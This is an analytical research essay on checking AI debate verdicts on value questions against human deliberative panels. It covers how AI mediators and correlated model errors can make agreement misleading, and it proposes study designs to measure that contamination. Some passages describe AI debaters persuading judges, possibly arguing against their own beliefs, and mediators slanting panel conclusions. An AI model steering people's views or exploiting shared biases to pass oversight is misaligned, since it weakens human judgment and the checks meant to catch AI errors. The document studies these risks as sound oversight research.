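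When the models judged alone, without any instruction about what to believe, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9% after it read the debates, though the fall was not quite significant (p = 0.068). GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, and the other three commercial models changed by about 3 points or less. Carro and colleagues suggest that Claude Sonnet 4 may be too close in ability to the debater to benefit from the debates. It may also find a related model's arguments unusually convincing. Results from a single model aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

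### Judges with opposed beliefs about COVID-19

People hold stronger beliefs about COVID-19 than about exascale computing. Half of the 68 judges in Rahman and colleagues' experiment accepted the mainstream scientific view of the disease, and half were sceptical of it. They took part in 448 debates and in 448 sessions where a single AI adviser argued for a randomly chosen answer. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the debaters and the adviser, and judges could question it between rounds.

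| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before adviser | After adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points in both groups. The figures in the paper's abstract, 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics, instead measure debate's lead over the single adviser. Only the lead among mainstream judges is statistically significant, and about half of it arose because the adviser made them less accurate. They abandoned a correct answer in 22.9% of sessions with the adviser, compared with 8.6% of debates.

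Judges with opposed general beliefs gained equally from debate, which is encouraging. However, the two groups were almost equally accurate to begin with, so a sceptical outlook didn't usually lead people to the wrong answer on these claims. The experiment provides little evidence about what happens when a belief strongly favours one side of the question, as a person's view of fairness may when the question is about the voting age.

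A researcher could still borrow the idea of recruiting judges from opposed camps. If supporters and opponents of letting 16-year-olds vote read the same debate, and most people in each camp pick "yes", the judges' earlier opinions can't fully explain the verdict. But their agreement could also reflect a bias in the arguments, since both camps read the same ones.

Rahman and colleagues also had GPT-4o judge the same claims as people. After a debate, GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time and people 70.1%, and the two agreed in 67.9% of cases. If their errors had been unrelated, they would have agreed in about 58% of cases (0.701 × 0.698 + 0.299 × 0.302) and both been wrong in about 9%. The reported figures imply that both were wrong in about 14%.

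Some of this overlap must come from claims that were difficult for everyone. Some may also come from misleading arguments by the debaters that worked on both people and GPT-4o. Either way, when a person and an AI system reach the same verdict after the same debate, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two judges who are each 70% accurate and make errors independently.

### Debaters' own leanings

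The experiments with answer keys assigned each debater a side. On questions of value, AI systems may argue better for the side they would choose themselves. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), the earlier study by Carro and colleagues, tested this on moral dilemmas and contested questions with four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

The researchers asked each model 300 questions five times and treated its most common answer to each as its belief. They then reworded the questions and dropped any on which a model changed its answer, which left 145. In the main set of debates, each pair of models argued both sides of every question, so no model benefited from getting the easier side. The researchers converted wins and losses into Elo ratings, the scoring system used in chess. All four models had higher ratings when they argued for the side they had chosen beforehand. Sessions with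 a single AI adviser showed the same tendency.

Carro and colleagues read this as support for debate's premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie, if lying means arguing against one's own belief. But another of their results fits this reading poorly. They had GPT-5 compare pairs of arguments that a single model had written on opposite sides of a question, with no indication of which side that model favoured. GPT-5 generally rated the arguments against the model's own belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence.

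If the debaters did not argue better for their own side, the judge may have agreed with them. The judge was Claude 3.5 Haiku, another language model, and its verdicts mostly stayed the same whoever was arguing. All four debaters consistently put keeping the law ahead of keeping a promise when the two conflicted. If Haiku shared this preference, whichever debater defended the law would tend to win, and debaters would appear more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. GPT-5's ratings may also be biased, so the question remains open, and an experiment with human judges would help to settle it.

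Under either explanation, an AI mediator could contaminate the panel. Suppose that most models, when asked directly, favour lowering the voting age to 16. If models argue more persuasively for the side they favour, the debater for "yes" has an advantage over an equally capable opponent, and a mediator built on a similar model could also make the case for "yes" more persuasively in its drafts. If instead the result comes from a preference that the debaters and the AI judge share, a mediator from the same family may share it too, and favour drafts that lean towards "yes".

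The leaning may not fully carry over to mediators, because they summarise other people's opinions and are not instructed to win. Tsirtsis and colleagues also found that models' stated opinions poorly predicted the bias in their rewriting. If GPT-5's ratings are right, a mediator might even write a better summary of the view it would reject. A researcher would therefore have to measure the bias in a mediator's drafts directly.

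### The state of direct evidence

A limited search found no study that scores AI debate verdicts on questions of value against the conclusions people reach after deliberation, with or without AI mediation. Carro and colleagues describe their 2025 study as the only debate experiment that doesn't use questions with known answers, but it had no panel to compare its verdicts with. They plan a separate paper on subjective questions, using measures such as bias and fairness. They point out that if a debate changes people's minds on such a question, their judgment hasn't necessarily improved. A reference standard would provide a way to check whether it has.

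The closest work found is *DeliberationBench* (2026), which uses deliberative polls to evaluate how language models influence people's political views. It measures how talking to a model changes users' opinions on a set of political questions, then compares these changes with those recorded in existing deliberative polls on the same questions. The comparison tests whether opinions moved in the same direction and whether the pattern was similar across topics and demographic groups.

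The researchers chose deliberative polls because participants learn about the issue and mostly change their minds for reasons they accept. If a model moves people in similar ways, the researchers treat this as initial evidence that its influence is acceptable. They add that similar results don't mean people changed their minds by the same process.

Comparing patterns is more informative than comparing a single answer. Two unrelated procedures will agree on a yes-or-no question half the time if each is equally likely to give either answer. They are much less likely to produce the same changes across dozens of questions and several groups of people. But a shared bias can also produce matching patterns, so the comparison is reliable only to the extent that the polls are independent.

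*DeliberationBench* concerns conversations with a language model and doesn't include a debate or a judge. To adapt it, a researcher would have AI systems debate the proposals from a past poll and compare the judges' verdicts with the participants' final ratings. A poll run without an AI mediator would be the best place to start, because its organisers have already paid for it and no AI mediator could have pushed its participants towards the debaters' side.

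## How shared errors make agreement misleading

Suppose a researcher compares debate verdicts with a panel's majority view on 100 yes-or-no questions, and the two match on 74. Even if the panel is known to be right on 85, the debates could be right on about 84 or on only 59, depending on how often the debates and the panel make the same mistakes.

This calculation assumes that every question has a correct considered judgment. Some value questions may have none, but errors can't be counted without this assumption.

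### The agreement formula

Let *a* be the share of questions on which the debate verdict is right, and *r* the share on which the panel, the reference standard, is right. If their errors are independent, both are right on a share *ar* of the questions. If their errors are related, both are right on a share *ar* + *c*, where *c* is the covariance between the verdict being right and the panel being right. A positive *c* means they tend to be wrong on the same questions. The other cells of the table follow because each row and column must sum to its total.

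| | Panel right | Panel wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict right | *ar* + *c* | *a*(1 − *r*) − *c* | *a* |
| Verdict wrong | (1 − *a*)*r* − *c* | (1 − *a*)(1 − *r*) + *c* | 1 − *a* |
| Total | *r* | 1 − *r* | 1 |

A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so the verdict and the panel agree when both are right and also when both are wrong. Adding those two cells gives

agreement = *ar* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *r*) + 2*c*

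Suppose debate is right 70% of the time and the panel 85%. The next table shows the results on 100 questions for three values of *c*.

| | *c* = 0 | *c* = 0.05 | *c* = 0.105 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 59.5 | 64.5 | 70 |
| Only the verdict right | 10.5 | 5.5 | 0 |
| Only the panel right | 25.5 | 20.5 | 15 |
| Both wrong | 4.5 | 9.5 | 15 |
| **Agreement** | **64** | **74** | **85** |

Debate is equally accurate in all three columns. With independent errors, the panel contradicts 10.5 correct verdicts and confirms only 4.5 incorrect ones, so debate looks worse than it is. When *c* is 0.05, the panel contradicts 5.5 correct verdicts and confirms 9.5 incorrect ones, so debate looks better than it is. The covariance can't exceed 0.105 here, because at that value the panel contradicts no correct verdicts.

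The two effects cancel when *c* = (1 − *r*)(2*a* − 1)/2, which is 0.03 in this example. Any larger covariance makes the debate look more accurate than it is.

A covariance *c* of 0.05 is realistic for a person and an AI system. The agreement between human judges and GPT-4o in Rahman and colleagues' experiment implies a value of about that size, although the judges and GPT-4o had all read the same debates.

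### What an agreement rate leaves open

The researcher sees the agreement rate but not the four cells behind it. If the panel is right 85% of the time, an agreement rate of 74% fits a debate that is right 84% of the time and errs independently of the panel. It also fits a debate that is right 70% of the time with a *c* of 0.05, and one that is right 59% of the time with the largest possible *c*. Asking 1,000 questions instead of 100 would measure the agreement rate more precisely but would not show which of these three cases is true.

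Medical statisticians have methods for correcting the results when they know how accurate the reference standard is. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* compares two of them, by Staquet and by Brenner. For a yes-or-no question with independent errors, the same idea gives

*a* = (agreement − (1 − *r*)) / (2*r* − 1)

With 74% agreement and a panel that is right 85% of the time, the corrected accuracy is 84%. If *c* is really 0.05, the true accuracy is 70%, so the corrected estimate is further from the truth than the raw 74%. This happens because the correction includes the extra agreement from shared errors in the accuracy estimate and then enlarges it.

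For an AI-mediated panel on questions of value, the researcher usually won't know *r* either, and so can't rule out even the worst case. If *c* is 0.12, two procedures that are each right only half the time still agree on 74% of questions.

### Dependent errors in medical tests

The most direct form of this problem in medicine is incorporation bias, in which the test under evaluation forms part of the reference standard. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* gives the example of a study of scans for detecting faults in a shunt, a tube that drains fluid from the brain. The reference standard was the decision to operate, and clinicians often use the scans to make such decisions. A panel whose mediator is the same model as the debaters comes close to incorporation bias.

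For example, Alkhattab and Bokhary (2026), in *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, reviewed 44 studies of AI systems that look for inflammation around the roots of teeth. In 34 of them, the reference standard was a person's reading of the same image the AI system read, or its source was unclear. A person and an AI system reading the same X-ray will both miss whatever it doesn't show. In a study of human cadavers, a single digital X-ray view revealed only 27% of the cases that tissue samples confirmed.

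One commercial AI product detected 92.3% of cases when the reference was an agreed human reading of the same images, but 47.9% when it was a blinded reading of three-dimensional scans. The evaluations may have differed in other ways too, but a 44-point gap would be hard to explain without the change of reference standard. AI debaters and an AI mediator that learned from much the same text are in a similar position to the product and the people who read the same images, so their agreement may also reflect shared errors.

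Tests can also share errors even when neither test is part of the other. For example, two tests for a parasite may both miss patients who carry few parasites. Statisticians call this conditional dependence, because the results remain related even among people who all have the disease. Pamela Vacek showed in 1985 that researchers who ignore it can misjudge how accurate the tests are.

*Effect of dependent errors in the assessment of diagnostic or screening test* notes that positively dependent errors raise agreement but don't necessarily lead to an overestimate of accuracy. This fits the example above, where debate still looks less accurate than it is when *c* is below 0.03.

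The traditional test for campylobacter, a bacterium that infects the gut, is to grow the bacteria from a patient's sample, which misses some infections. *Different latent class models were used and evaluated for assessing the accuracy* analysed 623 samples and found that using this method as the reference made all the newer tests look less accurate than they were. Similarly, if a debate agrees with a human-only panel less often than hoped, the panel's own errors may be part of the reason.

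Shared errors can do more harm when researchers compare two tests. *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* found in simulations that the estimated difference between two tests was strongly biased only when one test's errors were strongly correlated with the reference's and the other's were not. A researcher choosing between two debating models could easily face this situation. Suppose debates with model X are right 80% of the time, with errors independent of the panel's. Debates with model Y are right 70% of the time, but Y also mediates the panel, which makes their errors correlated (*c* = 0.05). X agrees with the panel on 71% of questions and Y on 74%, so a researcher who chose by agreement would pick the worse debater.

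### How often language models err together

The size of *c* depends partly on how often AI models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* compared 349 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and 71 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time in the larger comparison, compared with 13% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In the smaller comparison, the figures were 60% and 33%. This measure can't be used for yes-or-no questions, because two wrong answers are always the same.

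A more suitable measure is error consistency, which Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, extended to questions with more than two options. It takes the agreement beyond what independent errors would produce and divides it by the most that would be possible. For a yes-or-no question this is

κ = 2*c* / (1 − *ar* − (1 − *a*)(1 − *r*))

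In the running example, a *c* of 0.05 gives a κ of 0.28. Goel and colleagues applied their version of κ to 130 models and found that the mistakes of more capable models were more alike, even when the models came from different developers.

The researchers also had nine models judge, without an answer key, whether other models' free-text answers were correct. As the example of models X and Y would predict, all nine gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. One judge, a large Qwen model, accepted 71% of a small Qwen model's answers but only 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% right, compared with 41%).

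Newer models seem to share more of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models which of two AI answers was better and compared their choices with trusted labels. Among ten judges built from five small open models, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21. Among GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from different companies, it was 0.56. These three were right more than 90% of the time, but their errors often coincided. The correlations among leading models hardly changed after adjusting for how hard each choice was for the smaller models.

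Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation was 0.39, which made the nine votes equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

A correlation ρ gives the covariance *c* = ρ√(*a*(1 − *a*)*r*(1 − *r*)). The table applies the measured correlations to a debate that is right 70% of the time and a panel that is right 85%.

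| Models measured | ρ | Agreement | Agreed verdicts that are right | Wrong verdicts the panel contradicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (independent errors) | 0 | 64% | 93% | 85% |
| A leading model and a small open one (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.07 | 66% | 91% | 81% |
| Ten small open judges (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 71% | 89% | 74% |
| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 77% | 86% | 64% |
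| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 82% | 83% | 54% |

As the correlation rises, agreement becomes more common but less trustworthy. In this example, debate looks better than it is once ρ exceeds about 0.18. The low correlation between leading and small models suggests that a mediator whose abilities differ greatly from the debaters' would be more independent than a leading model from another company. But a weaker mediator might make more errors of its own, which would lower *r*.

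### From factual tasks to questions of value

These correlations come from tasks with answer keys, which a question like the voting age lacks. The closest evidence on values comes from PKU-SafeRLHF, a second dataset that Hossain and colleagues used, which records human preferences between AI answers with safety in mind. The three leading models matched its labels only 71% of the time, and their errors had a correlation of 0.60. By the formula, two such models would agree on about 84% of the choices, compared with 59% if their errors were independent. But the labels are annotators' preferences rather than considered judgments, so some of the shared "errors" may be cases where the models were right and the annotator was hasty.

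The causes of shared errors may also differ between factual tests and questions of value. On factual tests, models often choose the same plausible wrong option, and *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* explains many of the shared mistakes it found this way. On values, a shared error is more likely to be a bias, like the similar ones Tsirtsis and colleagues found across model families in rewritten posts. Such a bias does a great deal of harm on questions where it conflicts with considered judgment, but none where the two happen to match.

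*Understanding the effects of conditional dependence in research studies* (2016) explains that two tests share the most errors when an all-or-nothing factor strongly affects both. A leaning that applies only to some topics could be such a factor.

Suppose the debaters and the mediator share a leaning that is wrong on 20 of 100 questions. On those 20, the debate is right 30% of the time and the panel 45%. On the other 80, the debate is right 80% of the time and the panel 95%. Within each group, their errors are independent. Overall, the debate is again right 70% of the time and the panel 85%, *c* is 0.04, and they agree 72% of the time. When they agree, they are right 88% of the time overall, but only 26% of the time on the 20 questions where the leaning misleads them. The average correlation on factual tests could therefore seem tolerable even if agreement on the voting age meant that both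 were probably wrong.

### How much dependence a check can tolerate

A defender of AI-mediated panels could reply that a small amount of dependence does little harm. *Understanding the effects of conditional dependence* offers some support for this. In its simulations, ignoring dependence generally caused little bias, even when the shared factor was moderately strong.

The formula also supports the reply, provided that the mediator rarely decides the outcome. The correlations in the table are between models that answered alone, whereas people reach the panel's conclusion. Suppose the mediator's own answers have a correlation of 0.56 with the debate verdicts. If the panel adopted those answers, *c* would be about 0.09. If the mediator decides the majority on one question in five and the panel is equally accurate but independent on the rest, *c* falls to about 0.018. Debate then agrees with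 the panel 68% of the time, slightly less than its true accuracy. Agreement would overstate debate's accuracy only if the mediator decided more than about a third of the questions.

That much steering seems unlikely in a procedure like the Habermas Machine's, where participants mostly reported no change of view. It would also matter most when the panel is almost evenly split, and those results are weak evidence anyway. The calculation leaves out members who arrive already influenced by AI. Their presence would raise *c* whatever the mediator does.

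Another reply is that human panels share errors with human judges, so human-only deliberation isn't independent either. Kohli's data support this. He estimates that ten human labels per item are worth only 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, though that is still more than the models' two or so. The estimate treats the annotators as interchangeable and implies correlations of about 0.08 to 0.16 between their errors.

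In the running example, correlations of that size give a *c* of 0.013 to 0.026 and agreement of 67% to 69%. Shared human errors alone would still leave debate looking slightly worse than it is, but a much smaller contribution from other shared errors could then make it look better than it is. If human errors contribute 0.02 to *c*, an AI mediator contributes another 0.02, and the two add up, agreement rises to 72%, which is enough to have that effect. The true human overlap may also be larger, because Kohli's answer key was the majority label of the same annotators, which hides any mistake that most of them made.

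No panel is fully independent, but that doesn't make AI mediation harmless. If a human-only panel already shares some errors with a human judge, a few more introduced by AI mediation may be enough to make their agreement misleading.

### The value of disagreement

Contamination reduces the number of disagreements, but those that remain are still informative. In the running example, the panel is right in 71% of disagreements when errors are independent, in 79% when *c* is 0.05, and in all of them when *c* is at its maximum. Over 100 questions, the panel is right in 15 more disagreements than the debate is, whatever the value of *c*, because the difference between the two probabilities is *r* − *a*. Contamination removes equal numbers of both kinds of disagreement, so the debate is wrong in a larger share of those that remain.

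Shared errors are harmful because they let more wrong verdicts go unnoticed. The panel contradicts 85% of wrong verdicts when errors are independent, but only 68% when *c* is 0.05 and 50% when *c* is at its maximum.

Kohli found the same pattern. On one dataset, the nine models' majority answer was right 90.9% of the time when all nine agreed and 63.1% when at least one dissented, so disagreement was a useful warning even with an average correlation of 0.39. But unanimous answers were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas Kohli calculates that independent judges would have been unanimously wrong in only about 0.02% of such cases.

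This defence of a contaminated panel assumes that the AI mediator leaves the panel's accuracy, *r*, at 85%. If steering also lowers *r* to 70%, the same as the debate's accuracy, each side is right in half of the disagreements, whatever the value of *c*. A disagreement then shows that one side is wrong, but not which one. Similarly, at least one of the 15 models tested on Colombian law was right on 98.4% of the questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, because the votes alone didn't show which model to trust.

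However much contamination there is, a disagreement on a yes-or-no question means that either the debate or the panel is wrong, so 26 disagreements in 100 questions mean at least 26 errors between them. Agreement does not set a maximum number of errors, because the two would agree on all 100 questions whether they were both always right or both always wrong.

If the researcher already knows how accurate the panel is, the disagreement rate does set a minimum for the debate's accuracy, which can't be lower than the panel's accuracy minus the disagreement rate. With a panel that is right 85% of the time, 26 disagreements in 100 guarantee that the debate is at least 59% accurate, and five guarantee at least 80%. But the researcher needs evidence for the panel's 85% other than its agreement with the debate.

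## Study designs that measure the contamination, and what they cost

An agreement rate doesn't show how much of the agreement comes from shared errors. To find out, researchers can deliberately change the mediator and see whether the panel's conclusions change with it. Three proposed designs would do this, and experiments with moderators and writing assistants have already used parts of them.

### The same questions for human-only and AI-mediated panels

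The most direct test is a randomised comparison on questions that AI systems have already debated. For each question, the researcher recruits people from one pool and randomly assigns half to human-only groups and half to groups with an AI mediator. Everyone gets the same booklet and the same amount of time, nobody sees the debate, and each person gives a private rating at the end. The researcher checks which kind of group agrees with the debate verdicts more often.

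The human-only and AI-mediated groups should follow the same procedure. If the human-only groups met for a weekend and the AI-mediated groups typed for 15 minutes, the difference in their results would include the effects of time and conversation. To test the Habermas Machine, for example, people would have to draft the statements for the human-only groups in the same rounds. The study would need many drafters, because they differ in skill and opinion. Parisi and colleagues left human moderators out of their charity study partly to avoid this variation.

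This design measures what the AI mediator changes, but not whether the change is an error. Suppose debate is right 70% of the time and agrees with AI-mediated panels 4 points more often than with human-only ones. By the agreement formula, AI mediation could have raised the covariance *c* by 0.02, or it could have raised the panels' accuracy from 75% to 85%. Adding factual questions with known answers would show whether AI-mediated panels are more accurate on facts, but a mediator can be reliable on facts and slanted on values. The comparison also can't detect influence participants bring with them, because random assignment spreads it equally over both kinds of panel.

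Counting agreements is an expensive way to measure the effect. If the two kinds of panel reach different answers on 15% of questions, a researcher needs about 730 questions for an 80% chance of detecting a 4-percentage-point difference in agreement. At America in One Room's cost per proposal, the human-only panels alone would cost about $47 million.

It is cheaper to measure how far the mediator moves opinion towards the side that won the debate. Parisi and colleagues chose their number of groups with a standard formula. For an 80% chance of detection at the usual 5% significance level, it gives a sample of about

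7.85 / *d*²

where *d* is the average effect divided by its standard deviation. They counted groups instead of people, because members of a group influence each other. Here the unit is the question. If the mediator moves opinion 2 points towards the verdict on average, and its effect varies between questions with a standard deviation of 5 points, the study needs about 70 questions with 500 people in each panel, or about 150 with 100 people in each. The smaller panels need roughly 30,000 participations in total and the larger ones 70,000, so it is better to spread people over many questions.

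At the $15 an hour that Parisi and colleagues paid, hour-long sessions with the smaller panels would cost about $440,000 in participants' pay, plus pay for the human mediators. But an hour is far short of extended deliberation, so the result would apply only to short sessions.

### Different model families for debater and mediator

A crossed design shows whether contamination is worse when the debaters and the mediator come from the same family of models. Models from each family debate every question and mediate one panel on it. All the verdicts on a question can be compared with the same panels, so three families require three AI-mediated panels per question, not nine. The table gives invented agreement rates for two families, A and B, with human-only panels added.

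| | Mediator A | Mediator B | Human mediators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debater A | 78% | 74% | 68% |
| Debater B | 73% | 77% | 67% |

Debaters agree with panels mediated by their own family 77.5% of the time on average, and with the other family's panels 73.5% of the time. This 4-point gap isn't simply due to one model being better, because a better debater would tend to raise agreement across its whole row and a better mediator down its whole column. Differences in skill can still add a little to the gap. If A's debates and panels were both 10 points more accurate than B's, that alone would create a gap of 1 point.

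Debates also agree with the other family's panels 6 points more often than with human-only panels. Those 6 points could come from better mediation or from errors common to both families. Without the last column, a researcher could only compare the AI families with each other, which would show the 4 points but not these 6, and might conclude that using a mediator from another family solves the problem.

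The model families that Tsirtsis and colleagues tested slanted texts in similar ways when rewriting them, so errors shared across families are a realistic concern. The crossed design is still useful for choosing a mediator, but a small gap between families is not evidence that contamination is small.

### Mediators with opposed leanings

The researcher can also give the mediator a leaning deliberately. In discussions of the voting age, some groups get a mediator secretly instructed to favour 16, others get one secretly instructed to favour 18, and the rest get the ordinary mediator. Spada and Vreeland did something similar with human moderators, and Jakesch and colleagues did so with writing assistants.

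The comparison measures how much the mediator's slant changes the outcome. Suppose the two slanted mediators' drafts differ by 0.2 on a scale from 0 ("no") to 1 ("yes"), and final support for votes at 16 differs by 6 points. Support then moves about 3 points for every 0.1 of slant. If the ordinary mediator's drafts lean 0.05 towards "yes", it probably shifts support by about 1.5 points. The Habermas Machine's bias test was meant to estimate this effect, but it could use only the differences in slant that happened to arise between groups.

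Of the three designs, only this one can put an upper bound on the effect of an error common to all model families without using human-only panels. If strongly slanted mediators barely change the result, a shared leaning of a similar kind can't do much through mediation either. Slanting two mediators in opposite directions also reduces the sample needed. With groups of five and a within-group correlation of 0.05, detecting a 5-point difference between a slanted and a neutral mediator takes about 1,900 people per condition, while detecting the 10-point difference expected between two oppositely slanted mediators takes about 470.

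However, the experiment doesn't show which way an ordinary mediator leans. The researcher has to measure that separately, and position scores miss omitted arguments. People may also notice and resist a strong slant but accept a weak one, which would make the effect per unit of slant larger when the slant is weak. Testing several strengths would help. Because the design involves deception, researchers can use it only with panels whose conclusions have no official use, and they should explain the deception to participants afterwards.

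### Correcting many cheap panels with a few human-only ones

A researcher who already has some human-only panels can use them to correct results from many more AI-mediated ones. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced a general method for combining a few trusted measurements with many predictions. For averages, the method matches the "difference estimator" that survey statisticians had long used.

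Applied to debate, it works as follows:

1. Score the debate verdicts against AI-mediated panels on *N* questions.
2. Choose *n* questions at random and hold human-only panels on them too.
3. On those *n* questions, subtract the debate's error rate against the AI-mediated panels from its error rate against the human-only panels.
4. Add this difference to the error rate from step 1.

For example, debate contradicts the AI-mediated panels on 26% of 1,000 questions. On a subset of 50 of the 1,000 questions, it contradicts the AI-mediated panels 12 times (24%) and the human-only panels 14 times (28%). Adding the 4-point difference to the original 26% gives a corrected error rate of 30%.

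The correction gives an unbiased final estimate whatever the mediator's bias, even when the debaters' own model mediates the panel, because any agreement that contamination adds also appears in the 50 comparisons. Contamination does make the estimate less precise. The estimate is also an average over all the questions, so the researcher can't use it to determine whether the verdict on the voting age is wrong.

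The precision depends on two variances:

variance ≈ (variance of the cheap score) / *N* + (variance of the difference) / *n*

For a yes-or-no score with a 30% error rate, the variance is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. If the two kinds of panel score debate differently on 5% of questions, the difference is 1 or −1 on those questions and 0 on the rest, so its variance is about 0.05. With *N* = 1,000 and *n* = 50,

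0.21 / 1,000 + 0.05 / 50 = 0.00121

Getting the same precision from human-only panels alone would take about 174 questions (0.21 / 0.00121). The 95% margin of error is about 7 points, compared with about 13 for 50 human-only panels alone. If the two kinds of panel differ on 15% of questions, the variance is 0.00321 and the design is only as precise as about 65 human-only panels. Adding more AI-mediated panels hardly helps, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 50 comparisons. Even an unlimited number would raise the equivalent number of human-only panels only from 174 to 210 in the first case and from 65 to 70 in the second.

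These figures assume that the differences fall equally in both directions and that the 50 questions are separate from the 1,000. If the 50 are among the 1,000, a formula in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) gives about 181 and 69 instead. The calculation also relies on large samples. At a difference rate of 5%, the researcher should expect only two or three differences in 50 questions and has an 8% chance of finding none, in which case the estimated margin of error would be much too small.

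A difference rate of 5% may also be optimistic, because panels differ by chance. If each panel has a 5% chance of reaching a different majority than a very large panel would, two panels will disagree on 9.5% of questions even without contamination. At that rate, the design is worth about 100 human-only panels.

### Choosing how much weight to give the cheap panels

If the cheap panels are inaccurate enough, using them makes the estimate worse. *PPI++* (a 2023 follow-up) multiplies the cheap panels' scores by a weight that depends on how well they track the trusted ones. The table shows how many human-only panels would match the design's precision, with and without this weight, for *N* = 1,000, *n* = 50 and a 30% error rate.

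| Questions scored differently | Plain correction | With the best weight |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 174 | 192 |
| 10% | 95 | 112 |
| 15% | 65 | 82 |
| 20% | 50 | 68 |
| 30% | 34 | 54 |

*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) gives a rule of thumb for planning such a study. When cheap scores are abundant, the required number of trusted scores falls by a fraction roughly equal to the squared correlation between cheap and trusted scores. Here the reduction is about 78% at a difference rate of 5%, and 41% at 15%.

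The table assumes that the researcher knows the best weight, but in practice the researcher has to estimate it from the same 50 questions. The original paper on the weighted method describes it as always improving on trusted data alone. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that this is true only for large samples. With few trusted scores and a weak correlation, errors in estimating the weight can make the result less precise than it would be with trusted data alone. Using the same data to choose the weight and calculate the result also tends to make confidence intervals too narrow. Mani and colleagues recommend splitting the trusted data in half, using each half to choose the weight for the other, and averaging the two results.

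*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves a broader limit. If a cheap yes-or-no standard is no more accurate than the system it scores, no unbiased correction of this kind can save more than half of the trusted measurements. The limit does not apply when debate has a 30% error rate and an AI-mediated panel differs from human-only panels on 5% of questions, because the panel is much more accurate than the debate. But cheap panels become less useful as debate improves. If debate also contradicted human-only panels on only 5% of questions, the same AI-mediated panels could save at most half of the trusted measurements.

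Dorner and colleagues also show that a high agreement rate doesn't guarantee any saving. Suppose human-only panels reject 5% of verdicts and AI-mediated panels reject an unrelated 5%. The two kinds of panel agree on 90.5% of verdicts and give debate the same average score, yet the AI-mediated panels' decisions don't help predict which verdicts the human-only panels would reject.

### The price of the correction

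Suppose an AI-mediated panel costs one twenty-fifth as much as a human-only panel, which is roughly how paying 500 people for a Habermas Machine session compares with America in One Room's cost per proposal. Then 1,000 AI-mediated panels cost as much as 40 human-only panels, and the whole design costs as much as 90. If the difference rate is 5%, the design is as precise as 174 human-only panels. If the rate is 15%, it is only as precise as 65, or 82 with the best weight, so the researcher would have done better to spend all the money on human-only panels.

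A better mix would avoid that loss. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues derive the share of questions that should get the expensive measurement:

share = √(cost ratio × *D* / (*V* − *D*))

Here *V* is the variance of the human-only score and *D* is the average squared difference between the two scores, which for yes-or-no scores is the difference rate. With *V* = 0.21 and a cost ratio of 0.04, human-only panels should cover about 11% of questions when *D* is 0.05 and about 32% when it is 0.15. The plain correction saves about 56% of the cost of using human-only panels throughout in the first case, but only 9% in the second. Above a difference rate of about 20%, the AI-mediated panels aren't worth using.

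The saving therefore depends on the difference rate, which can't be measured without human-only panels. A pilot of 50 questions gives a rough estimate. If the two kinds of panel differ on three of them, the 95% confidence interval for the difference rate runs from about 1% to 17%, so the saving could be large or almost zero.

Researchers can learn more from the human-only panels by holding them on questions where the AI-mediated panels are most likely to be wrong. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues vary the chance of an expensive measurement between questions, then reweight the results to keep the estimate unbiased. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) uses past pairs of human and model answers to predict which survey questions need more human respondents. For contamination, good candidates for human-only panels would be topics on which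 many models lean the same way when they rewrite texts. A close vote is a poor guide because a mediator's bias can produce a large majority.

Whatever the method, the organisers must choose questions for human-only panels at random, with known probabilities. If they pick the questions that are easiest to discuss, the correction may not fit the rest. They must also keep the human-only results out of the mediator's training. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that using the same data to train a model and to correct it makes the model's errors look too small.

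### Simulated participants

A panel would cost almost nothing if AI systems could stand in for the participants as well as the mediator. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, tested whether they can by replaying 100 real group discussions of the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle in which people choose which cards to turn over to test a rule. Shao replaced each participant with an AI agent that started from that person's pre-discussion answer, then let the agents talk. The agents ran on a DeepSeek model in two modes, one for ordinary chat and one that reasons at length before it replies.

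In the 45 groups where every person had spoken, the human members all ended with the same answer 51.1% of the time. Their agents did so 85.2% of the time in chat mode and 95.6% in reasoning mode, overstating consensus by 34 and 44 points. The gaps were almost the same in a comparison of 98 groups that used the answers people submitted. Shao limited the comparisons because about a fifth of the people never posted a message, whereas the agents almost always spoke. Shao chose both comparisons after seeing the results, but the planned comparison of all 100 groups showed even larger gaps.

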